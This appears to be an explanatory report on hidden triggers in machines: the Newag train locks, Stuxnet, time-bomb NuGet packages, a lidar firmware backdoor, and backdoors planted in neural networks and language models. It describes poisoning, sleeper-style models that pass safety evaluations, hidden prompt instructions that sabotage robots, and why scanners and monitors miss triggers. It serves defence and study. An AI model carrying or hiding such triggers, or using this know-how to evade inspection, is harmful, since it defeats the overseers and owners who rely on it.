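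SPS complained to the competition authority in autumn 2022. The authority opened a preliminary inquiry on December 6, 2023, after journalists published the story. Grabiec told parliament that by March 2024 the authority had sent more than 50 requests for information, but that no company had the status of a party. One possible finding was abuse of a dominant position.

Grabiec also passed on the view of the rail safety regulator, which had found no evidence that the trains were dangerous. The stoppages reported to it had happened during maintenance, when the trains were out of service. The regulator also pointed out that recognized bodies had certified every vehicle. If Dragon Sector's analysis is correct, certification did not reveal the locks.

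Newag's civil suit against SPS and Dragon Sector began in Warsaw on August 28, 2024. The company sought nearly 6 million złoty (about €1.4 million), mainly for copyright infringement, and the judge rejected its request to hold the trial in private. Krechetov and Savenkova report that SPS was preparing a counterclaim that summer. A ruling by the European Union's Court of Justice allows the lawful buyer of a program to decompile it to correct errors, even by disabling a function. Newag argues that changing a stored value corrected no error, so the researchers had no right to decompile the software. Woźniak replies that a mechanic may need to understand an engine to learn which screw is loose. If Newag's argument prevailed, owners who examined a machine for hidden triggers could face a similar claim, particularly if they found nothing to repair.

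The latest official answer on record dates from May 2025. No official answer so far identifies who wrote the code or reports a charge against anyone, so its authorship should still count as unproven in late 2026.

### Stuxnet: recognizing one installation

An Impuls train could meet the idle condition by standing in the wrong place for three weeks. Stuxnet's trigger was much narrower, because its developers expected the program to spread to computers they did not want to damage. By late September 2010, it had infected about 100,000 computers, roughly 60 percent of them in Iran, according to the security company Symantec.

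Stuxnet crossed the air gap (the lack of an internet connection) at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant on USB drives and in project files that engineers carried between computers. On each computer, it looked for the Siemens software that engineers use to program industrial controllers. If it found the software and an attached controller, it checked the controller's model and the equipment connected to it.

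Symantec's analysts found that one part of the code required a particular communications card and at least 33 motor drives from two manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian. The motors also had to be running within a range of unusually high speeds. Even then, the program monitored normal operation for about two weeks before changing anything. It altered the speeds for less than an hour at a time, with weeks in between, while reporting normal readings recorded earlier. A second part of the code was written for 984 machines in six groups of 164, which matched the arrangement of centrifuges at Natanz.

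The trigger therefore combined identity, internal state and elapsed time. This explains why so many computers could be infected without any known physical damage at another plant, and why a laboratory could have run the program for months without seeing the payload unless it had assembled the same equipment. A Belarusian security firm discovered Stuxnet in June 2010 through the code that spread it, not through the trigger, after computers belonging to a customer in Iran kept restarting.

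Outsiders widely attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged responsibility. Its developers needed detailed knowledge of the plant to write such a trigger, and anyone who later read the code could see that knowledge in it. Analysts got a description of the target from the trigger's list of equipment.

USB drives and technicians' laptops could also carry code into a drone between flights, so the drone is isolated only while nobody can plug anything into it.

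### The NuGet packages: dates years ahead

By contrast, another set of malicious programs was not designed to select a victim. *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, 2025) describes nine harmful packages that someone using the name shanhai666 published in 2023 and 2024 on NuGet, a public library of ready-made components for developers who use Microsoft's .NET tools. Pandya works for Socket, a company that sells tools for finding such packages.

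The packages worked as described. Pandya reports that about 20 harmful lines were hidden among thousands of useful ones, and that the same user account had also published three harmless packages. Developers had downloaded the nine harmful packages 9,488 times, but that figure does not measure working installations, and Pandya does not identify a victim.

The distant dates are in packages for working with databases. One package activates on August 8, 2027, and others on November 29, 2028. After a package activates, each database query has a 20 percent chance of shutting down the whole program. A developer who installed the package in 2024 may have changed jobs by then, and the people investigating the crashes may not know the package is there.

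Removing a package from NuGet does not remove it from a product that already contains it. If that product is sealed, somebody would have to replace the software by hand before August 2027.

A ninth package, Sharp7Extend, targeted industrial controllers. Its name imitates Sharp7, a legitimate library for communicating with Siemens controllers, and it contains a complete working copy of that library. The harmful code could shut down the program as soon as the package was installed, again with a 20 percent chance at each operation, and was set to stop doing so on June 6, 2028. A separate function began to interfere with commands 30 to 90 minutes after the program started. From then on, about 80 percent of the affected write commands never reached the controller, but the program reported no error, so a valve might stay open after the software had apparently closed it.

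Pandya argues that the random element makes sabotage look like ordinary unreliability. This argument is more convincing for the lost commands than for the shutdowns. If each operation has a 20 percent chance of causing a shutdown, then at ten operations a minute the average wait is about 30 seconds, and the chance of getting through a full minute without a shutdown is about 11 percent. Anyone who tested the affected function at that rate would probably see a crash quickly, though they might blame the network. Commands are lost only after a delay, which would outlast a short test but not an overnight one.

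Pandya treats the industrial package's reversed date as part of the plan, since it causes disruption at once while the other packages collect victims. But it may have been a mistake, because swapping "before" and "after" in a date comparison would produce the same behaviour. The function that lost commands also tried to read a trigger date from a settings file, but the package contained no such date, so the code always used the short delay. Pandya calls this a disguise, though an unfinished feature would look the same. Like the Polish train's calendar, these details suggest that people who write hidden triggers also have trouble testing them.

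### When the trigger is also the key

Analysts could read all of these conditions once they had the code. Dragon Sector found the workshops' coordinates, Symantec found the number of motor drives, and Pandya found the dates. In 1998 James Riordan and Bruce Schneier described a way to keep analysts from reading a trigger condition in the code in *Environmental Key Generation towards Clueless Agents*. Security researchers now call the technique environmental keying.

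With an ordinary trigger, the program contains the expected value and the payload, so an analyst can read both. With environmental keying, the payload is encrypted and the program does not contain the key. Instead, the program computes a key from something it observes, such as the name of a file or a nearby network. This key decrypts the payload only at the intended target.

If the program needs to recognize the right value without storing it, it can store a hash instead, a kind of mathematical fingerprint that is easy to compute from the value but very hard to turn back into it. Riordan and Schneier called such programs "clueless" because someone who captures one cannot learn from it which value it checks for.

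An analyst can still guess. The work depends on how many values are plausible:

- A century contains about 36,500 dates. A computer that tries a billion values per second would test them all almost instantly.
- Dividing the Earth's surface into squares ten metres wide gives about 5 trillion locations. The same computer would need about an hour and a half.
- A random 128-bit number has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and no amount of computing would get through them.

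The first two figures are minimums, because an attacker can make each guess slower or require several values at once. Even so, a date is a poor secret. Riordan and Schneier also considered keys that a server releases at a set time, but a sealed machine could not receive one. A single wrong digit in the input produces a useless key, so the technique works better with fixed names and serial numbers than with camera images or other noisy readings.

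The spying program Gauss, which Kaspersky found in 2012 mainly on computers in Lebanon, used this technique. One of its modules was encrypted with a key derived from folder and program names, so it could open only on a computer with a particular combination of them. Kaspersky's researchers could see that the key came from such names, but they tried millions of combinations without success and then asked the public for help.

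Someone examining a drone's firmware could be in the same position. They might find an encrypted block and a routine that tries to decrypt it using the drone's serial number, but be unable to tell what the block does or which drone it is for. The owner of the targeted drone has an advantage because the right serial number is on the machine. If the key instead comes from a place the drone has not yet visited, the owner has to guess it too.

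The encrypted block is still visible. Firmware often contains encrypted or compressed data for legitimate reasons, so finding some does not prove anything is wrong. But even without decrypting the block, a buyer can ask the manufacturer what it is and which source file it came from, and reject the firmware if nobody can answer.

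## A backdoor inside a sensor: the 2026 lidar experiment

In an experiment published in June 2026, Hallyburton and Pajic of Duke University in North Carolina hid code in a lidar sensor's firmware, activated it with a brief light signal and recorded how the sensor's output changed. They then used the code against a military robot, which stopped in one trial, hit an obstacle in another and had to abandon its mission in a third. Because they had built the backdoor themselves, they could watch it work and already knew what each part was for, whereas investigators had to reconstruct the locks in the Polish trains from software they copied after the trains had stopped.

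### How lidar measures distance, and why vehicles trust it

The laser light that a lidar times has to reach an object and come back, so the sensor halves the distance it travelled:

distance = (speed of light × travel time) ÷ 2

Light reflected by a pedestrian 30 metres away returns after about 200 billionths of a second, and a timing error of one billionth of a second shifts the pedestrian's measured position by 15 centimetres. Before the vehicle receives any data, the sensor's processor has to pick out the reflections of the sensor's own pulses, filter out noise, convert times into positions and combine the positions into a point cloud. The sensor in the Duke experiment scanned its surroundings about ten times a second.

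A camera records brightness and colour, so software has to work out distances from the image. Lidar measures distances directly, and it works in the dark because it supplies its own light. This makes it an obvious choice for checking whether the road ahead is clear. Hallyburton and Pajic write that many vehicles use lidar as their primary sensor for finding obstacles, and that in many of them it is a single point of failure.

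A modern lidar is closer to a small computer than to a simple measuring instrument like a thermometer. It has its own processors and operating system, and permanent memory for firmware, calibration data and logs. Many models also accept software updates after delivery. Manufacturers typically encrypt the firmware, which makes tampering harder but also keeps customers from reading it. According to the Italian news site Startmag, which cites CNBC, carmakers usually have no access to the source code either.

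Certification does little to fill this gap. Hallyburton and Pajic argue that the main standards for vehicle cybersecurity and autonomous driving rely heavily on suppliers to certify themselves, and that a lidar often gets little independent security scrutiny once it is built into a larger machine. A carmaker may therefore rely on a computer it has never audited to detect pedestrians in the road.

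### The hidden code

The Duke researchers used an OS1-128, a lidar from the American company Ouster. Their hidden code ran near the end of the sensor's internal processing, after the sensor had calculated distances and before it sent out the point cloud. The code could add or remove points, and the vehicle would still receive data in the usual format at the usual times. It detected its trigger largely with functions that the sensor already had, so the researchers had to add very little code, which makes the backdoor harder to detect by its size.

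Ouster's engineers helped the researchers modify the firmware in a closed test environment, so the experiment skipped the step that a real attacker might find hardest. It does not show that anyone has breached Ouster's supply chain or could easily do so. The experiment most closely resembles an attack by a corrupt insider or by a manufacturer that wants the backdoor. An outsider would first have to get past the encryption and any signature checks, and the study did not measure how hard that would be.

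Someone sent the trigger signal with a handheld light source. This person had no network or physical access to the vehicle and could not see the sensor's data to check whether the signal had arrived. The signal also selected which of several payloads would run.

Earlier attacks on lidar needed no hidden code, but they demanded much more of the attacker. In 2023, researchers from the University of Florida, the University of Michigan and Japan's University of Electro-Communications used precisely timed lasers to create a blind spot large enough to hide a moving pedestrian in front of a vehicle. The laser has to keep hitting the sensor at the right moments for as long as the pedestrian stays hidden. With code already inside the sensor, the attacker only has to send a short message by light and can then stop transmitting.

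Sealing a driverless vehicle against outside signals, for instance by removing its radio, would not have blocked this trigger, because a lidar has to let in light at its own wavelength to work.

### How far the signal reached

Indoors, the signal activated the code from about 150 feet (46 metres), even when the operator pointed the light at a wall or ceiling instead of the sensor. It also worked up a stairwell, with the sensor on the fourth floor and the operator on the third, second or first. Outdoors, it worked at about 200 and 300 feet. Hallyburton and Pajic claim distances of more than 100 metres, but the longest trial they list was at about 300 feet (91 metres).

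For the tests in motion, the researchers mounted the lidar on a car's roof rails and drove it past a roadside operator on campus and suburban streets, at up to about 35 miles per hour. A person drove the car, and the lidar's data went only to a recorder. The tests therefore show that the signal can activate the code in a passing vehicle and alter its point cloud, but not how a driverless car would have reacted at that speed.

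A trial counted as a success if the code activated and changed the output in the intended way. The researchers list the settings in which this happened but give no success rates, so it is unclear how often the attack works at the distances they report. An attempt to send the signal through the window of a commercial building failed, possibly because the glass weakened the light.

During the outdoor driving tests, the code occasionally activated when nobody had sent the signal, which never happened indoors. Hallyburton and Pajic attribute these activations to random variation in sunlight that sometimes matched their short trigger. A longer trigger would match by chance less often, but the attacker would have to keep the light on the vehicle for longer. They leave that improvement to future work.

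These accidents weaken one of the reasons for using light as the trigger. The researchers had rejected timers partly because one might go off during testing, whereas a light signal would appear only when an attacker was present. But a carmaker that tested this sensor on a sunny road might have seen the payload run. Its engineers might still not have recognized it, since a lidar that briefly loses some points, or reports a figure that isn't there, looks much like one with an ordinary fault.

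### A pedestrian who was not there

One payload inserted a human-shaped group of points into the point cloud. The researchers used FCAF3D, an open-source neural network that finds objects in point clouds, to test whether driving software would classify the group as a person. They first retrained the network to recognize people, using 7,438 indoor scenes from the same model of lidar.

The retrained detector did well on ordinary indoor scenes, scoring 0.99 out of 1 on average precision, a measure that falls when a detector misses people or reports people who aren't there. For that score, a detection counted as correct if the overlap between the detector's box and the true box was at least a quarter of the total space the two boxes covered. When the researchers required an overlap of half, the score was 0.90.

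They then ran the detector on recorded data that contained the injected figure. The detector reported a person where the payload had placed the figure, and kept doing so as the attack continued.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because the detector's only category was "person". A detector that also recognized signposts and bushes might have classified the figure as one of those. The researchers had trained the detector themselves, and they did not build a labelled set of manipulated scenes from which to calculate an error rate. However, the example they present came from a place quite unlike the rooms in the training data, so the detector was not just responding to a familiar background.

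### Fail-safe and fail-dangerous

The last trials used an S-MET, an unmanned ground vehicle designed to carry soldiers' equipment. It steered itself using cameras and the same model of lidar. The operator stood about 30 metres away with the light source while others supervised.

In one trial, the payload put the lidar into an error state, and the sensor stopped sending data. The vehicle's health report registered the loss of data, and the vehicle made an emergency stop, although nothing was in its way.

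In another, the payload deleted the points directly ahead of the vehicle. The lidar kept sending data normally, but a real obstacle was missing from the point cloud, so the way ahead looked like open ground and the vehicle drove into the obstacle.

In the remaining trial, the payload placed false obstacles in the vehicle's path. It also added the empty "shadows" that appear in a point cloud behind solid objects, where laser light cannot reach. The vehicle tried to steer around the obstacles, but the payload kept putting them back in its path, and the vehicle eventually aborted its mission.

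The emergency stop was a fail-safe failure, meaning one that leaves a machine in a state that limits the harm. The collision was fail-dangerous, because the vehicle carried on in a way that could hurt someone. The vehicle could react to the missing data because its software detected that data was missing, but nothing about the complete, well-formed point cloud indicated that it was false. A design that handles every sensor breakdown correctly can therefore still leave the vehicle exposed to a sensor that works normally but outputs false data.

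The aborted mission is harder to classify. The vehicle hit nothing, but it was acting on false information, as it was before the collision, and a vehicle that swerves around a nonexistent obstacle may hit a person beside it.

A fail-safe outcome can still be dangerous, depending on where it happens. A robot that halts in an empty field harms nobody, but a car that halts on a motorway may cause a crash, and a military vehicle that halts under fire becomes an easy target. A drone in the air cannot safely switch off its motors, so its designers have to choose between hovering, landing and returning to base.

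An attacker may also prefer the fail-safe outcome because it looks innocent. Hallyburton and Pajic write that the emergency stop was indistinguishable from an ordinary sensor fault without a detailed forensic examination. This partly answers an objection that Robohub, a robotics news site, raised against an earlier kind of laser attack. Robohub argued that someone who has to be at the scene anyway has far easier ways to cause the same trouble. That is true of an attacker who only wants to stop one car, but less true of one who wants the owner to blame the sensor or who wants to stop one vehicle after another.

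The researchers describe one run of each payload on the vehicle. A single collision shows that the payload can cause one, but not how often it would, or whether it would work with a smaller obstacle or at a higher speed. The researchers published the detector, its training data and videos of the distance tests, but withheld the firmware and the vehicle video because they contain proprietary information, so outsiders cannot check the vehicle runs closely.

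#### An accidental date trigger

A real fault in 2024 suggests what a lidar payload could do to a whole fleet. The Next Web's *The Pentagon calls this Chinese firm a military company* reports that a faulty firmware update from Hesai, a Shanghai lidar maker, ran into a leap-year bug and froze all of the company's sensors on the same day. Hesai's chief executive, David Li, called it a coding error and said the company had fixed it within a day, and there is no evidence that it was anything else.

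The bug acted as an unintended date trigger. It got through Hesai's testing and took effect everywhere at once. A date would be a poor trigger for causing a collision, but it would suit an attacker who wants to stop a fleet, because they wouldn't need to know where each vehicle is. Hesai makes about a third of the world's automotive lidars, so a deliberate version could affect many brands of vehicle at the same time.

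### Why the cameras did not prevent the collision

The hidden code did not interfere with the vehicle's cameras. They failed to prevent the collision mainly because the vehicle relied on lidar for most of the geometric information it used to deal with obstacles. An obstacle in a camera image makes no difference unless some program compares the image with the point cloud and can apply the brakes. The researchers do not report whether the vehicle's camera software recognized the obstacle, so we cannot tell from the trial whether such a comparison would have prevented the collision.

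A comparison between sensors is also hard to design. Cameras and lidars sometimes disagree even without an attack, for example because of glare or fog, and a vehicle with one of each can detect the disagreement but not tell which sensor is wrong. In Duke University's *WARNING*, an article about an earlier study from the same laboratory, Hallyburton described pairs of cameras with overlapping views, which can estimate distance, as a more promising check on lidar. But he said nobody had sufficiently validated software for deciding whether the cameras and lidar agree, "or what to do if it is found they are inconsistent."

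University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes experiments in which repeated black-and-white stripes interfered with cameras' distance estimates, so that an obstacle could appear at the wrong distance. An attacker who combined such a pattern with a compromised lidar might make both sensors give the same false reading, although nobody has demonstrated that combination.

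The collision is therefore most relevant to vehicles that rely mainly on one lidar to check whether the path is clear. A robotaxi with radar, cameras and several lidars might have braked. Extra lidars would add little protection if they all ran the same compromised firmware, because one flash of light could activate the code in all of them.

Many small drones carry no lidar, so this trigger and these payloads would not work on them. But their cameras and satellite receivers also contain processors, which often run firmware from a supplier. The weakness created by relying on supplier firmware is more likely to apply to other machines than the result of any one trial.

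Hallyburton and Pajic argue that common defences would not have stopped their attack. Systems that look for laser interference would detect only a brief flash, and systems that monitor the network would receive normal data. They would rather protect the firmware itself, then have the sensor prove which code it is running, and use comparisons between sensors only as a backup. Their arguments are reasonable, but they did not test any specific defence, so the experiment cannot show how well any of them works.

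### The industry's reply

In July 2026 CNBC broadcast a documentary about Hesai, which the US Defense Department lists as a Chinese military company. Pajic showed CNBC a compromised lidar that reported objects that weren't there and failed to report real ones, according to Quartz (2026). Li replied that Hesai's sensors cannot store data, that the company publishes its firmware for anyone to examine, and that autonomous vehicles also have cameras and radar.

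Li's point about storage applies to a different accusation, that the sensors could spy on Americans. A payload that deletes a pedestrian from the lidar data does not need to record anything or send it to China. Public firmware is a better answer if it is published in a form outsiders can understand and they can confirm that the sensors run the same version. The argument about cameras and radar is sound for a lidar that stops working, since the vehicle can detect the failure and rely on its other sensors. It is less convincing for a lidar that keeps sending believable but false data, as the S-MET collision showed.

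The compromised sensor came from Ouster, an American competitor of Hesai, and contained a backdoor only because the researchers put it there, so the experiment is not evidence against Hesai. US congressman John Moolenaar, who wants to phase out Chinese lidar, based his doubts on other products. "We've seen back doors in robots," he said in remarks excerpted in the House Select Committee on China's *ICYMI* (2026). That may be a reason to examine Hesai's firmware, but it does not show what the firmware contains.

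Gil (2026), in *U.S. Government Lab Reportedly Probing Chinese Lidar Security Risks*, relays a TechCrunch report that Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, is testing Chinese-made lidars for vulnerabilities. TechCrunch's two unnamed sources said one or more companies in the electric and autonomous vehicle industry were paying for the work. If the laboratory only operates the sensors and watches their output, it could easily miss a backdoor like the one from Duke, because the point cloud would look normal without the right signal.

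## Triggers inside neural networks that steer machines

The backdoor in the Duke lidar was ordinary code, so an analyst with a decrypted copy of the firmware could, in principle, find the lines that checked for the light signal. Much of the software that steers autonomous systems consists of neural networks, which have no such lines. A neural network turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output by combining it with thousands or billions of stored numbers called weights. A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights, adjusting them after each batch of examples until the outputs are mostly right.

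A neural backdoor is a trigger-dependent behaviour stored in those weights. Usually many weights contribute to it, and the same weights also do the network's legitimate work, so an inspector has no suspicious instruction to read. The attacker trains the network to make this total as small as possible:

L(θ) = average of ℓ(f(x), y) + λ × average of ℓ(f(x′), t)

Here f is the network with weights θ, and ℓ measures how wrong an output is. The first average covers clean inputs x, which have correct answers y. The second covers inputs x′ that contain the trigger and compares the network's output with t, the output the attacker wants. λ sets how much the second average counts. A network that does well on both is accurate on clean inputs, so it passes an ordinary accuracy test.

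An attacker can get much the same effect without touching the training program, by adding mislabeled examples that contain the trigger to the training data. Researchers had studied this method, called data poisoning, for years before Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg used it in 2017 to plant backdoors in neural networks. They called the resulting networks BadNets. One was a traffic-sign classifier that classified a stop sign as a speed-limit sign if the stop sign had a particular sticker on it.

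*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) reported no known incidents of poisoning attacks on autonomous vehicles. Later evidence also comes from experiments, most of them in simulation.

### A robot that stops short of its charger

Younesi, Lucia and Youssef (2026), in *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems*, simulated a two-wheeled robot that checks stock in a shop and returns to a charger. Its controller is a neural network that takes the robot's position, heading and destination and outputs a speed for each wheel. The researchers left the controller's weights unchanged and added a much smaller network beside it. This second network takes the same inputs and outputs a single number, and the software multiplies both wheel speeds by that number.

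That number stays close to 1 almost everywhere, so the robot drives normally. In one version of the attack, it drops to about 0 within a square 20 centimetres wide around the charger, and the robot stops about 9 centimetres short. In another version, the number jumps to 10 and the robot speeds up. But the controller slows the robot as it nears its destination, so the tenfold increase starts from a low speed, and the researchers report no simulated collision.

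Younesi and colleagues concede that a plain rule in the code could do the same thing, but they argue that an auditor would recognize such a rule more easily than a small network that looks harmless. Based on the published layer sizes, the extra network has about 4,600 weights and the controller about 100,000, so size alone would not reveal the extra network. But an engineer who had the original design would see that the second network was not part of it.

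### Stones underfoot

A backdoor in the weights of the main network adds no extra component that could reveal it. Some experimental robots use a vision-language model, a neural network that handles both images and text, to decide where to go next. In *STEPTRIGGER*, Zhang, Obidov and Yang (2026) further trained such a model to react to the ground under the robot's feet.

The robot was a simulated Unitree Go1, the robot dog whose remote-access service caused the dispute in 2025. When it walks over a dense patch of small stones, the pressure readings from its feet become irregular. The backdoored model is then supposed to steer the robot towards a blue cylinder that stands in for a person. The readings also become irregular when the robot bumps into a wall or stops abruptly, so the researchers trained the model to ignore those events.

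They then tested the model's decisions on 240 recorded situations, without moving a robot. It behaved normally in 79 of 80 ordinary cases and in 74 of 80 cases with a misleading bump. It chose the cylinder in 61 of the 80 cases with the real trigger. The robot turned towards the cylinder in some full simulation runs, but the researchers give no success rate for these.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the attack would succeed more often in practice, because a robot crossing the stones makes several decisions and any one of them can start the payload. Repeated chances also make false alarms more likely. If each misleading bump had an independent 7.5 percent chance of starting the payload, as the test suggests, ten bumps would start it more than half the time. An owner might well notice that the robot dog heads for people after brushing against furniture.

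The researchers say the 240 test cases were held out from training, but they trained the model on all 124 real-trigger examples in the collection they describe. They do not explain where the other 80 came from. If the two sets overlap, the 61 successes partly measure how well the model memorized its training examples.

The way other vehicles move can also trigger a backdoor. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks Against Offline RL Agents*, Chen (2025) planted such backdoors in five learned driving agents. Zhang and colleagues cite a physical-world attack from a 2024 study, TrojanRobot, in which an object in the camera's view activated a backdoor in a robot that handles objects.

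### Instructions hidden in a prompt

The most reliable of the robot attacks worked through the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any other input, and left the model's weights unchanged. *Silent Sabotage* (Obidov, Akki and colleagues, 2026) describes this experiment, in which a robot's own past movements act as the trigger. A language model controlled a simulated four-legged robot that had to find its way out of a room. The researchers used the system prompt to instruct the model to stop the robot whenever its list of recent actions contained a certain sequence of three moves.

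The researchers tested three language models with three types of robot in three rooms, running each combination ten times. In 269 of the 270 trials with the trigger, the robot failed to leave the room. In the other, it started so close to the door that it left before the trigger appeared. They inserted the three moves into the robot's action record themselves after its first twenty steps. The trials therefore show that language models follow such an instruction, but not how often a robot would make these moves by itself.

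Without the trigger, the robots got out in 240 of 270 trials. The researchers report no trials with a clean prompt, so it is unclear whether the hidden instruction caused any of the 30 failures.

A hidden instruction is much easier to remove than a backdoor in the weights. Anyone who can open the prompt can read the instruction and delete it, whereas a neural backdoor stays in the model whatever the prompt contains. Obidov and colleagues assume that the supplier runs the model as an online service and keeps the prompt secret. Sealing helps the defender because a sealed robot cannot use an online service. The prompt must be stored in the machine, where an owner with access to the memory can look for it.

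Both attacks differ from a jailbreak, in which somebody words a request so that the model ignores its safety rules. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots controlled by language models, treats jailbreaks, backdoors and prompt injection as separate types. In prompt injection, an attacker slips instructions into what the model reads while it is working. A jailbreaker has to communicate with the robot during the attack, but a backdoor can still work long after whoever planted it has gone.

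### VillainNet and the 66-fold search

A defender who suspects a neural backdoor may have to examine more than one network. A SuperNet is a family of networks, called subnetworks, that share one set of weights. The machine's software switches between them as conditions change. For example, a driverless car might slow down and use a large, accurate subnetwork in a storm, then switch to a smaller, faster one when the sun comes out. A single SuperNet can contain up to 10¹⁹ subnetworks.

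Because the subnetworks share weights, ordinary poisoning affects all of them, and a defender can find the backdoor by testing any one. *VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to confine the backdoor to a chosen subnetwork or a small group. The payload runs only if the trigger, a coloured square in the image, appears while a chosen subnetwork is active. The attack worked 75 to 99.9 percent of the time in the chosen subnetworks and was usually close to chance in the others, although in one test it worked 72 percent of the time in a subnetwork that was not the target.

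The paper's best-known figure is that a defender has to test 66 subnetworks on average to find the backdoor, so the search takes 66 times as much computation. The figure is calculated correctly, but it averages twelve versions of the attack for which the expected number of tests ranged from 15 to 250, with a median of only about 30. All twelve used the same SuperNet and the same set of traffic-sign images.

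In some ways the figure understates the defender's difficulty. Oygenblik and colleagues calculated it by applying their trigger to 1,000 randomly chosen subnetworks and counting those in which it worked unusually well. A real defender does not have the trigger, so matching the figure would require a detection tool that never missed the backdoor in those subnetworks. Even with such a tool, if one subnetwork in 66 reveals the backdoor, a defender would have to test about 200 for a 95 percent chance of finding it.

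On the other hand, a car is unlikely to use most of its 10¹⁹ subnetworks. It will probably use those with the best balance of speed and accuracy, and a defender who knows which ones they are can test them first.

Georgia Tech's announcement of the research describes a scenario in which hackers hold the passengers of a self-driving taxi hostage. The experiments used networks that classify small pictures of traffic signs, animals and vehicles, and did not involve a real or simulated car.

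### Backdoors that no practical test can find

VillainNet makes a backdoor take longer to find, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors can't be found by any practical search. They consider a customer, such as a bank, that hires a company to train a network. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it slightly alter any input to get the output it wants.

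One of their theorems applies when the customer can run the network but not look inside. The company adds a check for a digital signature, the same technique used to sign code. The network treats part of every input as a possible signature, and the check changes the output only if the signature is valid. Nobody can produce a valid signature in a realistic time without the secret key, so the customer will not find an input on which the backdoored network behaves differently, however many they try.

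This works with any network. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. A customer who inspects the network may notice the signature check but still cannot find an input that passes it.

Another theorem covers a customer who receives all the weights and the training data. Even then, no efficient test can tell the backdoored network from an honest one. The company follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that fill the network's first layer. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are too hard for any efficient algorithm. It also applies only to a kind of network with one hidden layer, whose first layer stays random. (A similar construction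 for a second kind of one-layer network relies on a different assumption.)

The second theorem does not establish that a driverless car's perception network can hide an undetectable backdoor, because such a network has many layers and training changes all of them. The first theorem covers these networks, but the attacker must control parts of the input precisely. Somebody who holds a sign up to a camera cannot set the exact value of each pixel. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes could make the trigger tolerate some noise, but they did not test this with a camera.

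In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa describe a weakness in the 2022 lattice-based construction that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them. Someone without the key can efficiently find altered inputs that are even more effective than the key holder's, so the backdoor gives its owner no real advantage. Bogdanov and colleagues' construction does give the owner an advantage, and it works in deep networks. Even with unlimited computing power, a test for the backdoor can do only slightly better than guessing.

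This construction still requires a random first layer that compresses the input, and later layers that neither exaggerate nor flatten differences too much. Its payload is unusual in that the key holder can make the network process two very different inputs almost identically, which could help to hide an object. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated this on pictures of ankle boots.

All these constructions require the attacker to control the training process or the finished weights. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker who acts only through the labels of poisoned data cannot get the same protection. If a network can learn the trigger from labelled examples, the defender can obtain a copy of the rule by running the same training procedure on a similar number of examples, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender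 to learn. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with the proof.

But the defender needs the full weights and inputs already labelled as triggers or non-triggers. A drone's buyer has no examples of the trigger if the backdoor has never been active. Kaneko's result is therefore more useful to investigators after a series of incidents than to an inspector before purchase.

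### Detection and removal in practice

Most real attackers will not use the constructions in these proofs, and detection tools can find many simpler backdoors. The strongest recent results are for language models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that relies on models' tendency to memorize poisoned examples. It tries to extract those examples, looks for recurring text, and ranks the candidates by their effect on the model. It identified 36 of 41 models backdoored to produce a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The clean sample is small, so even a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of them.

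The scanner mainly looks for fixed pieces of text and may miss triggers that depend on context. This is a serious limit for robots, whose triggers may be a position or a pattern of foot pressure. Language models can also have triggers that depend on context. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes models that pass standard safety evaluations but turn harmful when the prompt mentions a certain year.

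A detection tool can be useful even if it does not find the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model whose trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment". The paper's method produced similar phrases, such as "you are now deployed". None of them activated the backdoor, but an investigator could use them to decide where to look.

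Other tools examine a network's internal signals while it runs. In controlled tests, simple classifiers that read these signals could tell when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, scoring above 99 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. In principle, even a sealed machine could carry such a monitor, but it would have to look for the right signal. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a model in which a short Latin phrase switches the output from English to French. Through most of the network's later layers, a classifier that identified languages still labelled the signal as English, so a defence that searched for signs of French there would have found nothing.

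An owner may also try to remove a backdoor without finding it, but ordinary safety training does not do this reliably. Disturbing the network's internal signals during training improved removal in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. Further training still offers no guarantee, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that an attacker can rebuild any network so that the standard training method leaves its weights unchanged, although an owner might find the lack of change suspicious.

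They also proposed averaging a network's outputs over several noisy copies of each input, which cancels any trigger that is small compared with the noise. This would hardly help the robot in the shop, because noise large enough to blur a 20-centimetre square around the charger would probably spoil the steering too. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, 2024) gives methods that provably remove even undetectable backdoors. The method that cleans a whole model requires the correct answers to follow a fairly simple mathematical pattern, and no one has proved that they do for recognizing pedestrians.

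### When clean data makes the poison stronger

Checking the training data before using it seems safer than searching the finished network, but it can still miss a backdoor. One check is to train a trial model on a supplier's data and see whether it misbehaves. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) showed in November that a data set can pass this check and still create a backdoor later, once somebody adds clean data to it.

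In one experiment, a language model instructed to answer in German generated lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added a much larger set of clean lists for other users, the resulting model answered 72 percent of prompts from Michael in German, and none from anyone else. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

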